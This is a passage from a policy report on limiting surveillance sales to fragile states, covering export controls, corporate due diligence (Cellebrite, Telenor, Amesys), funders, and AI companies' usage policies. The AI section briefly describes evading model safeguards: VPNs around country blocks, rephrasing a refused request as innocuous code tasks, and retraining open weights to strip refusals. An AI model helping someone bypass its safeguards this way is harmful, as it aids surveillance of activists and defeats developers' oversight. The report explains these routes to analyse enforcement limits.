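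The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021 to coordinate their approach. Its 2023 code of conduct commits signatories to consider human rights when they license dual-use technology. But the code is voluntary and leaves each decision to national officials. Poland, for example, has already made its own assessment of the human rights risk in a sale of interception technology to Rwanda and found none.

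A similar code now covers commercial hacking tools. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) advises governments that support the code on how to use export licensing against the spread and misuse of these tools. Shared standards could reduce the advantage a company gains by moving to a country with weaker checks, but they would do little about competition from countries that don't support the code.

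### Substitution, resale and systems already in place

A buyer refused by one supplier can look for another. This is easiest for cameras, which many companies make, and harder for the best phone-hacking tools, which require rare knowledge of security flaws. The Institute of Development Studies reports that Chinese companies have been taking phone and internet interception business in Africa from European and American ones. Price and credit, rather than export controls, may explain much of that shift.

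Resale can hide the final user, so a licence for delivery to a company may give little indication of which police force will eventually use the equipment. Bulgaria licensed exports by Circles to two affiliated companies in Israel, and the records described by Human Rights Watch also include private customers elsewhere. Under the EU's guidelines, exporters should look into distributors and resellers, but only "to the extent possible", and a small exporter may not be able to trace equipment through two more countries.

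Governments can also build simpler systems from face-matching software that anyone can download for free. The Wassenaar list generally excludes software in the public domain. An engineer with this software and a database of identity photographs could search pictures of a demonstration without buying a licensed product. It is much harder to connect thousands of cameras, run a command centre and keep everything working, so controls on training, integration and support may be more effective than controls on the matching software alone.

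Equipment that police already have is the hardest to control. An exporting government can stop new parts and updates, which would gradually weaken a complicated network. But it has little control over stored records or over cameras that local contractors maintain, as they do in Myanmar.

### Refused, diverted or prevented

A refused sale does not necessarily prevent abuse. Suppose an authority refuses to license interceptors for 20 police forces. Within a year, 12 buy equivalent devices from another country, five buy worse ones and three give up. At most eight forces then have less capability than they wanted. Some of those eight may use informers to arrest the same activists, and others may have wanted the devices only to find bombers.

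Counting licences or closed sales offices therefore measures only the first step. The table shows what the main cases can and cannot establish.

| Case | Sales refused or ended | Signs of diversion to other suppliers | Evidence of abuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU licensing in 2024 | 13 refusals | Cannot be judged from EU totals | Cannot be judged from EU totals |
| Sandvine | Left 32 countries and planned to leave 24 more | Geedge took over in Pakistan | Plausible where no replacement was available, but not measured |
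| Huawei after its US listing | The listing restricts its supplies, not its sales | Not applicable, since buyers can keep the same supplier | No clear effect visible in Uganda's case |

Blocking an export could still help even if it only delays a government in getting a system. If an election is three months away and a replacement takes a year to install, the delay may protect opposition organisers when they most need it. A less capable substitute may also spare some people. To establish either effect, researchers would have to compare arrests or censorship in countries that lost a supplier with those in similar countries that did not, and find out what the governments that lost one bought instead.

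Controls could also affect companies before they apply for a licence. A firm that expects years of disputes with regulators may decide not to develop a crowd-scanning product. Neither the EU's refusal totals nor the Sandvine case can show how often this happens. Secrecy about licences makes it harder for supporters and critics of controls to prove their claims.

### What controls could cost legitimate police

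Police in fragile states also use these tools to protect people. The EU acknowledges in its own guidelines that surveillance technology can help prevent and investigate crimes, including terrorism. In Iraq, insurgent violence fell as the mobile network expanded, and researchers thought interception was one possible reason. Imposing a blanket ban on selling interception equipment to a government facing daily bombings could therefore lead to more deaths.

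Companies made a related argument when BIS asked in 2020 for comments on possible new controls. Of the 22 responses, 11 preferred controls on particular end users and end uses to a broader list of products. They argued that lists would cover too many harmless sales and soon become outdated. Some cited face recognition's uses in airports, in keyless cars and in criminal investigations under proper legal safeguards. Many of these commenters had a commercial interest in weaker controls, but their point about product lists is sound, as face recognition shows.

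Controls on end users also have drawbacks. In some countries one department runs the police, ambulances and fire brigade, so a ban on sales to the police could also deprive rescuers of equipment. The 2024 US proposal would have excluded civilian rescue services from the controls and required case-by-case review for combined departments. It would also have allowed exports needed for public health or safety, including items that protect lives in stations and airports.

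The EU refused only 13 licences for surveillance items in 2024, so there is little sign that it denies much equipment to legitimate police. Delays and paperwork may still discourage some useful sales. An authority can also approve part of a request, so it might license bomb-detection equipment but refuse a system that intercepts the phones of an entire neighbourhood.

A refusal may also lead the police to buy from a less careful supplier. A cautious seller can train officers, keep records and withdraw support if it discovers abuse, but only if it checks for abuse and is willing to lose the contract. Sandvine now monitors for misuse where it still does business, but this does not protect people in the countries it has left.

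## What due diligence by sellers and funders has changed

A company can turn down a sale, limit what its product does or cut off a customer who misuses it, without waiting for a government to refuse an export licence. In the best-documented cases, companies did so mainly after researchers, campaigners or litigants put pressure on them. Those cases concern phone-unlocking tools, a mobile network and internet monitoring, but the same checks apply to street cameras.

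### What the guidelines and EU law ask

Human rights due diligence is a company's process of finding, reducing, tracking and reporting the harm its business may cause to people. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set it as a standard for every company, and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies follow them closely. Neither is binding. Governments that have signed up to the OECD guidelines run National Contact Points, which hear complaints and publish findings but cannot order compensation.

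A company that causes or contributes to harm should help to remedy it, while one linked to the harm only through a customer has a weaker responsibility. The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025) on the phone company Telenor gives three tests of contribution: how much the company's conduct raised the risk, how foreseeable the harm was, and how far the company reduced it. A seller that trains officers to track march organisers is therefore more clearly responsible than one whose ordinary traffic cameras the police later misuse.

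Under the guidance, a company should make more thorough checks in conflict areas because conflict makes severe harm more likely. It should repeat these checks as conditions change, consult the people at risk, and plan how it would leave.

The EU turned part of this guidance into law in 2024 with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, then cut the directive back before it applied to anyone. An amendment in 2025 postponed it. Another, in February 2026, limited it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. The Dutch research organisation SOMO counts 1,400 corporate groups that the directive still covers (*Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*). Covered companies have to comply from July 2029. The 2026 amendment also removed the EU-wide rule on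 civil liability, so victims will depend on national law to sue.

Even for those groups, the directive mostly covers suppliers and distribution, not how customers use a product. Human Rights Watch notes that it covers dual-use items only up to the export-licensing process. Under the directive, a large European camera maker would have to look for forced labour among its suppliers, but would not have to check whom the police put on the watchlist.

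### A camera contract in a conflict-affected state

A company bidding to supply cameras and face-matching software for a capital city would first find out which unit will run the command centre, which other agencies can search the footage, and who owns the local contractor. If the army ruled the country until recently, the company should also consider who would control the system after a coup.

The company would then search court records and human rights reports for past abuses by these bodies, and talk to local lawyers, journalists and minority groups. If the intelligence service has tortured opponents but the traffic police have a clean record, a sale to the traffic police might be defensible, provided the intelligence service cannot use the system.

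A contract could limit a watchlist to people whose inclusion a judge has approved, forbid transfers to other agencies, and let the company suspend its service. A clause that requires only "lawful" use adds little protection in a country where the law treats an unauthorised march as terrorism.

Companies can build some limits into the product. The software could delete old footage automatically, offer no search by description and require a case number for every search. Officers could enter false case numbers, but an inspector could later check them against court files. An annual licence would let the company reconsider the sale each year.

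Once the system is running, someone has to read the search logs for signs of misuse, such as a sudden increase in new names before an election. The police are unlikely to let a foreign company see the names of their suspects, so the contract would probably have to give this job to an independent auditor with security clearance.

If the logs show that officers are tracking march organisers, the company could switch off face searches and leave the emergency call line running. It should also preserve the evidence and help those harmed, for example by paying for their lawyers or compensating them. Telling victims that the police tracked them may be dangerous, so the company would need advice from local groups on how to do it.

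### Cellebrite in Serbia, Jordan and Kenya

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells tools that copy the contents of a phone, often without its passcode. Unlike most spyware, these tools require officers to physically have the phone. Officers can use the same tool on a bomber's phone or a journalist's.

In February 2024 police in Serbia, which was not on the World Bank's last combined list, took the journalist Slaviša Milanov to a station after a seemingly routine traffic stop. They had him leave his phone at reception. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reported traces of a Cellebrite product on the phone. Amnesty's *Serbia* (2025) reported that Cellebrite's tools enabled the authorities to infect phones with spyware in some Serbian cases.

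On 16 December 2024, Cellebrite (2024) promised to investigate. SHARE Foundation (2025), a Serbian digital rights group, reported that nine days later police detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling-party rally, and that Amnesty found Cellebrite's tool had been misused on his phone too. On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell which units lost access or whether any have regained it.

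Findings in Jordan and Kenya have so far had less effect. Jordan was not on the World Bank's last combined list. *From Protest to Peril*, by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, presents seven cases in Jordan from late 2023 to mid-2025. The researchers examined phones in four cases and obtained court records in the other three. One phone belonged to a human rights defender whom a court fined 5,000 dinars (about $7,000) for posts criticising Arab governments' policies towards Israel.

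Cellebrite's spokesperson did not deny the Jordanian findings, according to The Record. The company sent Citizen Lab a general description of its safeguards but did not explain how it judges whether a country's security practices meet human rights standards.

In Kenya, police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who now plans to run for president, in July 2025. When they returned his Samsung phone in September, it no longer required a password. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) found traces of an application that it attributes to Cellebrite, dated to the two days after the arrest. The application's name also appears in files that carry Cellebrite's digital signature, so the evidence that police used the tool is strong, though it does not show how much data they copied.

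The Kenyan authorities mentioned a search warrant when they described the seizure. A contract that requires only that officers have a warrant might therefore have allowed the search. Citizen Lab argues that the company should also have considered Kenya's record, including the killing of at least 60 people during the 2024 protests, which a quick online search would have revealed.

Citizen Lab (2026) asked Cellebrite how it would remedy any harm in Kenya and whether it would consider "customer-watermarking", which could help investigators trace an extraction to a customer. The company did not answer those questions, according to CyberScoop's *Citizen Lab links Cellebrite to the hacking of a Kenyan presidential candidate’s*. Cellebrite told CyberScoop that it investigates "credible, substantiated evidence" sent directly to its team and does not "respond to speculation". By June 2026, the company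 did not appear to have cancelled its contracts in Kenya or Jordan.

It is unclear why Serbia was treated differently. The spyware may have made a licence breach easier to establish, or the company may have valued its Serbian contracts less. Its published criteria are too general to test either explanation.

### Why cutting off a customer may not work

Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it was ending its business in Russia. On or around 17 June, Russian authorities used its tools on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist who was later sentenced to four years in prison. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* bases this finding on traces on the phone and on a Russian interior ministry report that names the Cellebrite products.

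The tools could work offline and kept many of their functions after updates stopped. In *Response Requested*, the company's marketing chief, David Gee (2026), called any use in Russia after March 2021 "entirely unauthorized" and said the old equipment would not work on modern phones. That may be true in 2026, but it did not protect Pivovarov three months after the withdrawal, when his iPhone 12 was a current model.

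Cellebrite says it is moving all customers to subscriptions, and that devices will stop working as soon as a licence expires. If this works, it would solve much of the problem for new equipment. But after the company cut off the authorities in Hong Kong, resellers reportedly continued to supply them with tools and updates, so Cellebrite would also need to control who can renew a subscription.

A hard cut-off can also hinder legitimate investigations. Cellebrite says its products support nearly 3 million lawful investigations a year. If a company disables every licence in a country because one unit searched activists' phones, detectives may be unable to open the phone of a suspected bomber. If each unit had its own licence, the company could stop the abuse with less harm to other investigations, provided the units do not share equipment.

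### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, began operating in Myanmar in 2014 and had 18 million customers there by 2021. Norway's contact point praised much of Telenor's early work. The company had identified real-time interception of calls as a serious risk and published information about official requests for data.

Telenor had not planned for full military rule. In January 2021 a consultancy warned that official demands had become more frequent and more severe. Myanmar's army took power a few weeks later, before Telenor could act on the warning.

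The authorities often asked for past records, such as call logs. Telenor received 153 requests in 2021, up from 97 in 2020, and met 96% of them. After the coup it complied with every request. A single request could cover several people, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK estimated that the requests affected about 1,300 customers.

Telenor had installed and tested equipment for intercepting live calls but refused to activate it. Activating it would have exposed customers to further danger and breached European sanctions. Telenor therefore decided to leave, but every way of leaving put people at risk. The table lists the main likely effects of each choice.

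| Choice | Possible benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | An owner that resists interception | More data requests and threats against staff |
| Hand back the licence | The company's involvement ends | The military government could take over the network and its records |
| Switch off the network | No new call records | Millions lose a way to get help, and staff may face reprisals |
| Sell the business | Service and jobs continue | The buyer gets the records and interception equipment |

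In July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. It argued that the sale would keep an operator independent of the military in the market. But by November it was publicly known that the military would require a local majority owner. The eventual partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, had close ties to the military. Telenor completed the sale, which included the customer records and interception equipment, in March 2022.

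Telenor told the contact point that it could not delete the records first. Its data centre was in an area under martial law, where staff caught deleting data could have faced execution without trial, and deletion would have taken long enough for the military to notice.

### What Telenor could have done differently

The Norwegian National Contact Point found that Telenor's due diligence did not match the severity of the risks. It accepted that protecting staff was essential but objected that Telenor always put staff first, without weighing the danger to particular customers. It also found that Telenor should have reassessed the whole sale once local majority ownership became a condition. The contract did not require the buyer, M1, to adopt any human rights policies.

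Telenor (2025) disagreed, arguing that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk, and that the contact point had left out important facts because they were confidential. It also pointed out that international guidance first formally recommended in 2022 or 2023 that companies plan their exit before entering a market.

Telenor's argument about staff safety is strong for the months after the coup, when refusing a request or wiping a server could have got someone killed, but it is weaker for the years before. The company already regarded activating interception as unacceptable and knew the authorities were pressing for it, so it could have foreseen that it would be forced to leave. It could have kept fewer records, or taught customers at risk how to protect themselves from data requests, while doing so was still fairly safe.

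A human rights clause would probably have done little to restrain a buyer close to the military. It could have given Telenor a contractual claim against M1, but M1's local partner would still have faced the same orders from the government.

### The legal claims against Telenor

In April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of customers whose data the company had shared. SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* reports that the plaintiffs are claiming €9,000 per customer and know of at least 1,253 phone numbers. If each number belonged to a different person, the claim would total about €11.3 million. SOMO supports the lawsuit, so its account gives the plaintiffs' side.

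The military requested the call records of Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former lawmaker, on 31 October 2021. Soldiers arrested him 18 days later, and the military executed him in 2022. According to the claim, staff in Myanmar had thought that handing over the records would probably lead to his arrest, and had told the Norwegian headquarters that they would comply. Police rearrested Aung Thu, an activist, at the prison gate as he was about to leave, less than a month after the military had requested his data.

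The timing does not prove that Telenor's records led to the arrests. The contact point thought such data could have been "part of the puzzle" but did not investigate individual cases. Informers, other companies' records or earlier surveillance might have been enough to make the arrests without Telenor's records.

Telenor says it had no real choice (Hallam, 2026, *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data*) and considers the claim unlikely to succeed (DVB, *Telenor faces lawsuit over claims it exposed Myanmar customers’ data*). On 17 September 2026 a district court allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected customers except those who opt out. Telenor appealed on 16 October, and the non-profit responded on 2 November. The court has not yet decided whether Telenor is liable.

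Telenor has paid for a study of digital risks in Myanmar. The contact point also wants it to help pay for a relief fund for people whose data puts them at risk, and Telenor says it will continue to explore the idea. Former customers would need the money while they are still in danger, possibly years before the court cases end.

### Amesys, Nexa and criminal liability

The French cases test whether people who sell surveillance systems can be held criminally responsible when their customers commit torture. In October 2011, FIDH, an international human rights federation, and a French partner filed a complaint about Amesys, which had supplied monitoring equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. In 2017, they filed a second complaint about sales to Egypt by Amesys's successor, Nexa Technologies.

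Judges charged Amesys, Nexa and several executives in 2021. Under French law, charging is a formal step in an investigation that requires serious or consistent evidence but does not establish guilt. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives over Libya but cancelled those against two employees, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2022).

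To convict someone of complicity, prosecutors have to prove that the person knowingly assisted the crime. Showing that Libya's government was notorious for torture may not be enough. They would have a stronger case if records showed that the sellers knew which unit would use the system and how it treated the people it identified, and helped it anyway. A careful review of the buyer could therefore become evidence against a company that ignored its findings.

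The executives deny the charges, and the cases were still open in May 2026, more than fourteen years after the first complaint. The cases show that sellers can face a long criminal investigation, which may deter others, but they have not yet produced a verdict on how much a seller must know about a customer's conduct to be guilty.

### What funders check

A lender or donor can set conditions before any equipment arrives. For example, it could pay in stages and withhold the last payment until an auditor has inspected the watchlist rules. This gives it more influence than a seller has after being paid in full.

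The EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, set up in 2015 to address migration and instability, paid for security equipment and training as well as development projects. One project planned surveillance equipment for Niger, which the World Bank placed under conflict in its last combined list. The equipment included a phone interception centre and an IMSI catcher. In 2021 the campaign group Privacy International and several others complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

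The Ombudsman found in 2022 that the Commission could not show a coherent and structured approach to assessing the fund's effects on human rights. She suggested that project documents set out human rights risks, and the measures to reduce them, in a separate section. Her suggestions are not binding. The fund had stopped committing money to new projects at the end of 2021, so the finding mattered mainly for later programmes.

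The Commission updated its general guidance on human rights in foreign aid in June 2021, before the Ombudsman reached her decision, so the update cannot be counted as a result of her finding. A project that the Commission redesigned or refused because of a human rights assessment would be better evidence of change. In Niger, such an assessment would have had to consider the possibility of a military takeover, which happened in July 2023.

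Other donors may give tools directly, without a loan or tender. The United States and Interpol reportedly gave Cellebrite products to the authorities in Ghana, where police have arrested journalists and searched their phones for sources. In such cases, the donor has to check the recipient as carefully as a seller would.

China Eximbank's contracts for safe-city loans to Nigeria and Mauritius are secret, so if they contain human rights conditions, people there have no way to complain about a breach. Auditors in Mauritius could not see the whole contract. A lender could at least insist that the national audit office see all of it.

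Avoiding police projects is only a partial safeguard for a lender, because new rulers could search a civilian identity register that it had financed. Many people feared this in Afghanistan.

### What made companies act

Companies have often cut off customers after evidence of abuse became public. The table compares the main cases. The timing suggests what influenced each company but does not prove it.

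| Case | What came first | What the company did | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite in Serbia | Amnesty's tests of phones | Stopped use by some customers | Traces on phones, but not who lost access |
| Cellebrite in Russia | A legal petition in Israel in 2020 | Ended contracts in 2021 | Later use on an activist's phone |
| Cellebrite in Bangladesh | A campaign over its US stock market listing | Announced its exit in 2021 | The announcement |
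| Cellebrite in Kenya and Jordan | Citizen Lab's tests of phones | No known cancellation | Traces on phones, and court records in Jordan |
| Telenor in Myanmar | An order to activate interception | Sold the business | The sale and the data requests |
| Amesys and Nexa | Complaints to French prosecutors | Denials by executives | The charges, but no verdict |

Researchers can act quickly only if they can examine the right device. In Serbia, Milanov noticed that his phone's settings had changed and took it to Amnesty. Most people whose phones police return will not have them tested. Someone filmed by a street camera has nothing to take to a laboratory, so researchers would need leaked files, court records or access to search logs. Gee also objects that Citizen Lab has not investigated Magnet Forensics, a Canadian competitor. A company without published abuses may therefore simply have received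 less attention, though this does not weaken the findings about Cellebrite.

Investors have the most influence when a company needs their money. Cellebrite warned in a 2021 filing to the US securities regulator that revelations of abuse could hurt its revenue. A supplier that is owned by a state or financed by a government bank may have little reason to worry about shareholders. Courts can obtain internal documents that neither investors nor researchers would see, but their rulings may come too late to help the people harmed.

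The companies' own checks may have prevented more abuse than the public record shows. Cellebrite says it has voluntarily stopped selling in more than 60 countries since 2020, far more than campaigners have linked to particular scandals. It has not published the full list with its reasons, so some of those countries may have been small markets it was ready to leave anyway. Telenor's refusal to activate interception equipment is a more specific example of a company enforcing its own limit, though the claim that the equipment stayed off also comes from Telenor.

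Gee says Cellebrite does not deal with countries that are under US, EU, British or Israeli sanctions or blacklisted by an international anti-money-laundering body. Outsiders can check a country against those lists, but the rule would not exclude Kenya or Jordan. The company also says it reviews measures of democracy, human rights and the rule of law each year. Outsiders would need to know which scores lead Cellebrite to refuse a sale and which police units it has approved to test that review.

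## What usage policies of AI and cloud companies can enforce

A company that runs software on its own servers can cut off a customer at once, which Cellebrite could not do with the tools it had left behind in Russia. AI and cloud companies set out the grounds for cutting off customers in their usage policies. These policies do not affect police who run Huawei's face recognition in their own command centre. They matter more for general-purpose AI models, which officers can use to summarise intercepted messages, write surveillance software or search video by description.

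### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most explicit rules on policing. It bars customers from using the company's Claude models for face recognition, predictive policing or tracking people without their consent. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to such terms.

The table compares it with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, and the licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. Moonshot, a Beijing company, has published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it.

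| | Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | Google, 17 December 2024 | Moonshot's K3 licence, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | No use to target or track people without consent | No live identification in public places, no face databases without consent | No use by US police, no live identification without consent | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | No rule |
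| Tracking individuals | Not without consent | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling | No ongoing surveillance without consent | Not without consent | No rule |
| Predictive policing | Forbidden | No forecasts about a person based solely on traits or profiling | No forecasts about a person based solely on traits or profiling | No specific rule | No rule |
| Censorship for a government | Forbidden | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No rule |
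| Government customers | Separate terms for some | Police and security uses need approval | Some exceptions for police | General exception for public benefit | No rule |

OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules on crime prediction apply to forecasts about individuals, so police may still be allowed to forecast which streets will have robberies. The ban also covers only predictions based "solely" on a personal profile, so software that combines a profile with arrest records might fall outside it. An OpenAI help page on complying with the EU's AI Act shows that the Act contains a similar ban. The companies' contracts can thus apply a rule much like Europe's to police in Kampala, where the Act does not apply.

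Anthropic's usage policy explicitly prohibits predictive policing but allows aggregated or anonymised analysis that does not serve a prohibited purpose. It is unclear whether a forecast for a whole district would violate the policy.

Only Anthropic specifically forbids helping a government choose content to censor. A ministry may not use Claude to pick out posts for removal, though a platform may use it to find a call to burn a village. The rule makes no exception for real incitement, so it could do harm in a country with communal killings.

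Microsoft's rules are somewhat less strict for police outside the United States, as Biometric Update noted in 2024. Microsoft forbids all police forces to run live face recognition on body cameras and other mobile cameras. Its consent rule also seems to forbid a live watchlist at the bus station. But Microsoft can approve some customers to identify people by their faces, so police outside the United States might get permission to search for a face in a stored photograph.

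Moonshot AI's licence requires users to obey the law and sets commercial conditions for large businesses. The company's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), in force since 4 August, set stricter rules for the chatbot it runs itself. They limit its use to purposes such as personal learning and entertainment. They also forbid content "subverting state power", a rule more likely to affect a government's critics than its police.

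### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic may agree separate terms with "certain governmental customers" if it considers the safeguards adequate. Google may allow a use it otherwise forbids when substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Microsoft lets police infer sensitive facts about people, such as their religion, if they do so lawfully and under judicial oversight in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". Myanmar would fail that test, but Microsoft does not explain how it would judge a country whose courts are independent only in some cases.

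OpenAI's earlier terms required approval for national security and intelligence uses, and since 20 November 2026 police have needed it too. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, retaliation against people who lawfully exercise their rights, and automated decisions that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. It prioritizes the United States and its allies, but also considers human rights and oversight.

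These principles do not exclude an elected government in a fragile state. However, OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can meaningfully oversee their use, and many such governments would find that condition hard to meet. OpenAI expects its decisions to create a body of precedent, but it has committed to sharing that precedent only within the company. People in Nairobi might therefore never learn that OpenAI had approved their police as a customer.

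### How a company enforces its rules

Suppose an intelligence officer wants an AI model to help write software that ranks protest organisers by influence.

The company may first block the officer's country. Anthropic, for example, forbids access from outside its supported regions. The officer can try to get around the block with a VPN, as Russian users did before OpenAI banned them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). Blocking a country also shuts out its journalists and human rights lawyers.

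The company may also check the officer's identity. ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026) reported that, under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can ask some users for a government identity document and a photo or video of themselves. An outside firm, Persona, compares the face with the document, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. This could stop a lone impostor, but a security service can issue its officers genuine passports in false names. Honest users from fragile states may have no identity documents to submit.

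Even if the officer gets an account, the model would probably refuse a plain request to rank the organisers of a march. The officer could instead ask for code that counts how often social media accounts reply to one another, a common task in marketing.

The company can also look for patterns across many requests. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find misuse, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. These checks involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as content moderation. If the officer asks for a summary of everything a named man has posted, neither the software nor a reviewer may be able to tell whether the man is a bomber or a protest organiser, and better software cannot remove this limit.

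When a company finds a breach of its usage policy, it can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers many kinds of breach, so it does not show how many users were tracking people for a government.

Finally, the company can publish what it found. A public report can help other companies recognise the same users and warn the people they were targeting, but it also shows those users how they were detected.

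### Where the model runs

A company can enforce its rules only if it can detect misuse, and that depends largely on whose computers run the model. The table shows the usual situation, though contracts can give the developer more or less access.

| Where the model runs | What its developer can usually see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Requests, answers and account details | Refuse requests or close the account |
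| On a reseller's or cloud company's servers | Mainly what the reseller passes on | Press the reseller to act, or end their contract |
| On the buyer's own machines | Usually nothing | Withhold updates or sue over the licence |

Even when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer may not know who the end user is. A contractor could build an investigation tool on Claude and sell it to the police, and Anthropic might know only the contractor. OpenAI accepts that its visibility may "appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive government settings, although misuse may do the most harm there.

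Resale adds companies between the developer and the user. Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers. OpenAI requires businesses to get approval before they give others direct access to its models. A reseller can also have stricter rules than the developer. According to SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, Microsoft extended its code of conduct in June 2026 to every model that customers deploy through its Foundry service, including models it neither makes nor sells. Police using a Moonshot model there would have to follow Microsoft's rules on surveillance, even though Moonshot's licence has none.

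Customers could avoid a host's rules by choosing another host. Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through a single marketplace by late July 2026. Databricks, an American company that also offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use them to build competing products. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which could in principle include limits on surveillance.

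A police force with its own servers can run Moonshot's model without a hosting company. The licence exempts internal use from its commercial conditions, and Interconnected, a technology blog, expects that organisations can use the model internally for free. Users may also retrain it, so a skilled team could try to remove its refusals. Moonshot would have no account to close and might never learn who had downloaded the model.

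Running a large model takes expensive chips, reliable electricity and engineers, which many police forces in fragile states lack. The running costs that shut down Nigeria's cameras could shut down an AI server too. But smaller open models run on much cheaper equipment and may be good enough to sort posts or translate messages.

### Accounts that OpenAI closed

OpenAI provides the best public record of enforcement against surveillance projects, but the main cases concern China, which is not on the World Bank's list of fragile states. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user who had asked ChatGPT for help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The user said the tool was for a government client and would scan sites such as Facebook, X and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content.

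The company also banned a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". According to Engadget, the tool would help track the movements of people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

These bans stopped ChatGPT from helping with documents. The probe's developer had not used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself, so the probe, if it existed, could have kept working after the ban. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used the probe. The developer could also have taken the paperwork to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that banned users increasingly seemed to be working with several models.

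In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to CyberScoop, the user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", which revealed a campaign to harass and silence China's critics at home and abroad. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

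The refusal did not stop the campaign. VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*, a summary of OpenAI's findings, describes how the user later came back for help with a report on the campaign. The summary also describes hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, so closing one ChatGPT account would hardly slow it. Publishing the findings probably achieved more, because it gave critics and other platforms evidence they could not have collected themselves.

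OpenAI's later reports cover covert influence campaigns as well. One of them, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two Russian and Iranian operations that involved fake journalists and a fake think tank rather than surveillance tools.

### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

Microsoft went further in September 2025, when it withdrew services from part of the Israeli military. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Israel is not on the World Bank's list of fragile and conflict-affected states, but the Bank classified the West Bank and Gaza, where the callers lived, as in conflict on its last combined list.

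Microsoft said in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August articles, it opened a second review. Microsoft did not read the customer's files, so it relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. This second review found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

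The decision ended the unit's use of those services but did not delete the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August articles and planned to put it in Amazon's cloud. Moving thousands of terabytes takes time and money, and a new host may not offer the same tools. Still, no public evidence shows that the unit recorded fewer calls afterwards.

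The case also shows the limits of what a cloud company notices. Microsoft could have measured how much the unit was storing, but it acted only after journalists with sources inside the Israeli military and Microsoft described what the files were. Some of those recordings may have helped Israel prevent attacks. Microsoft objected to the mass surveillance of civilians, not to all intelligence work, and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

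### When a government rejects the limits

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how a powerful customer can respond to limits on how it uses AI, though the United States is not a fragile state and its courts can rule against its military. American agencies had complained about Anthropic's terms before the dispute. Gizmodo, citing Semafor, reported that the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement had run into the company's restrictions on surveillance.

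The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026). The government made a parallel designation under another law. The Pentagon's designation could make federal contractors wary of using Claude.

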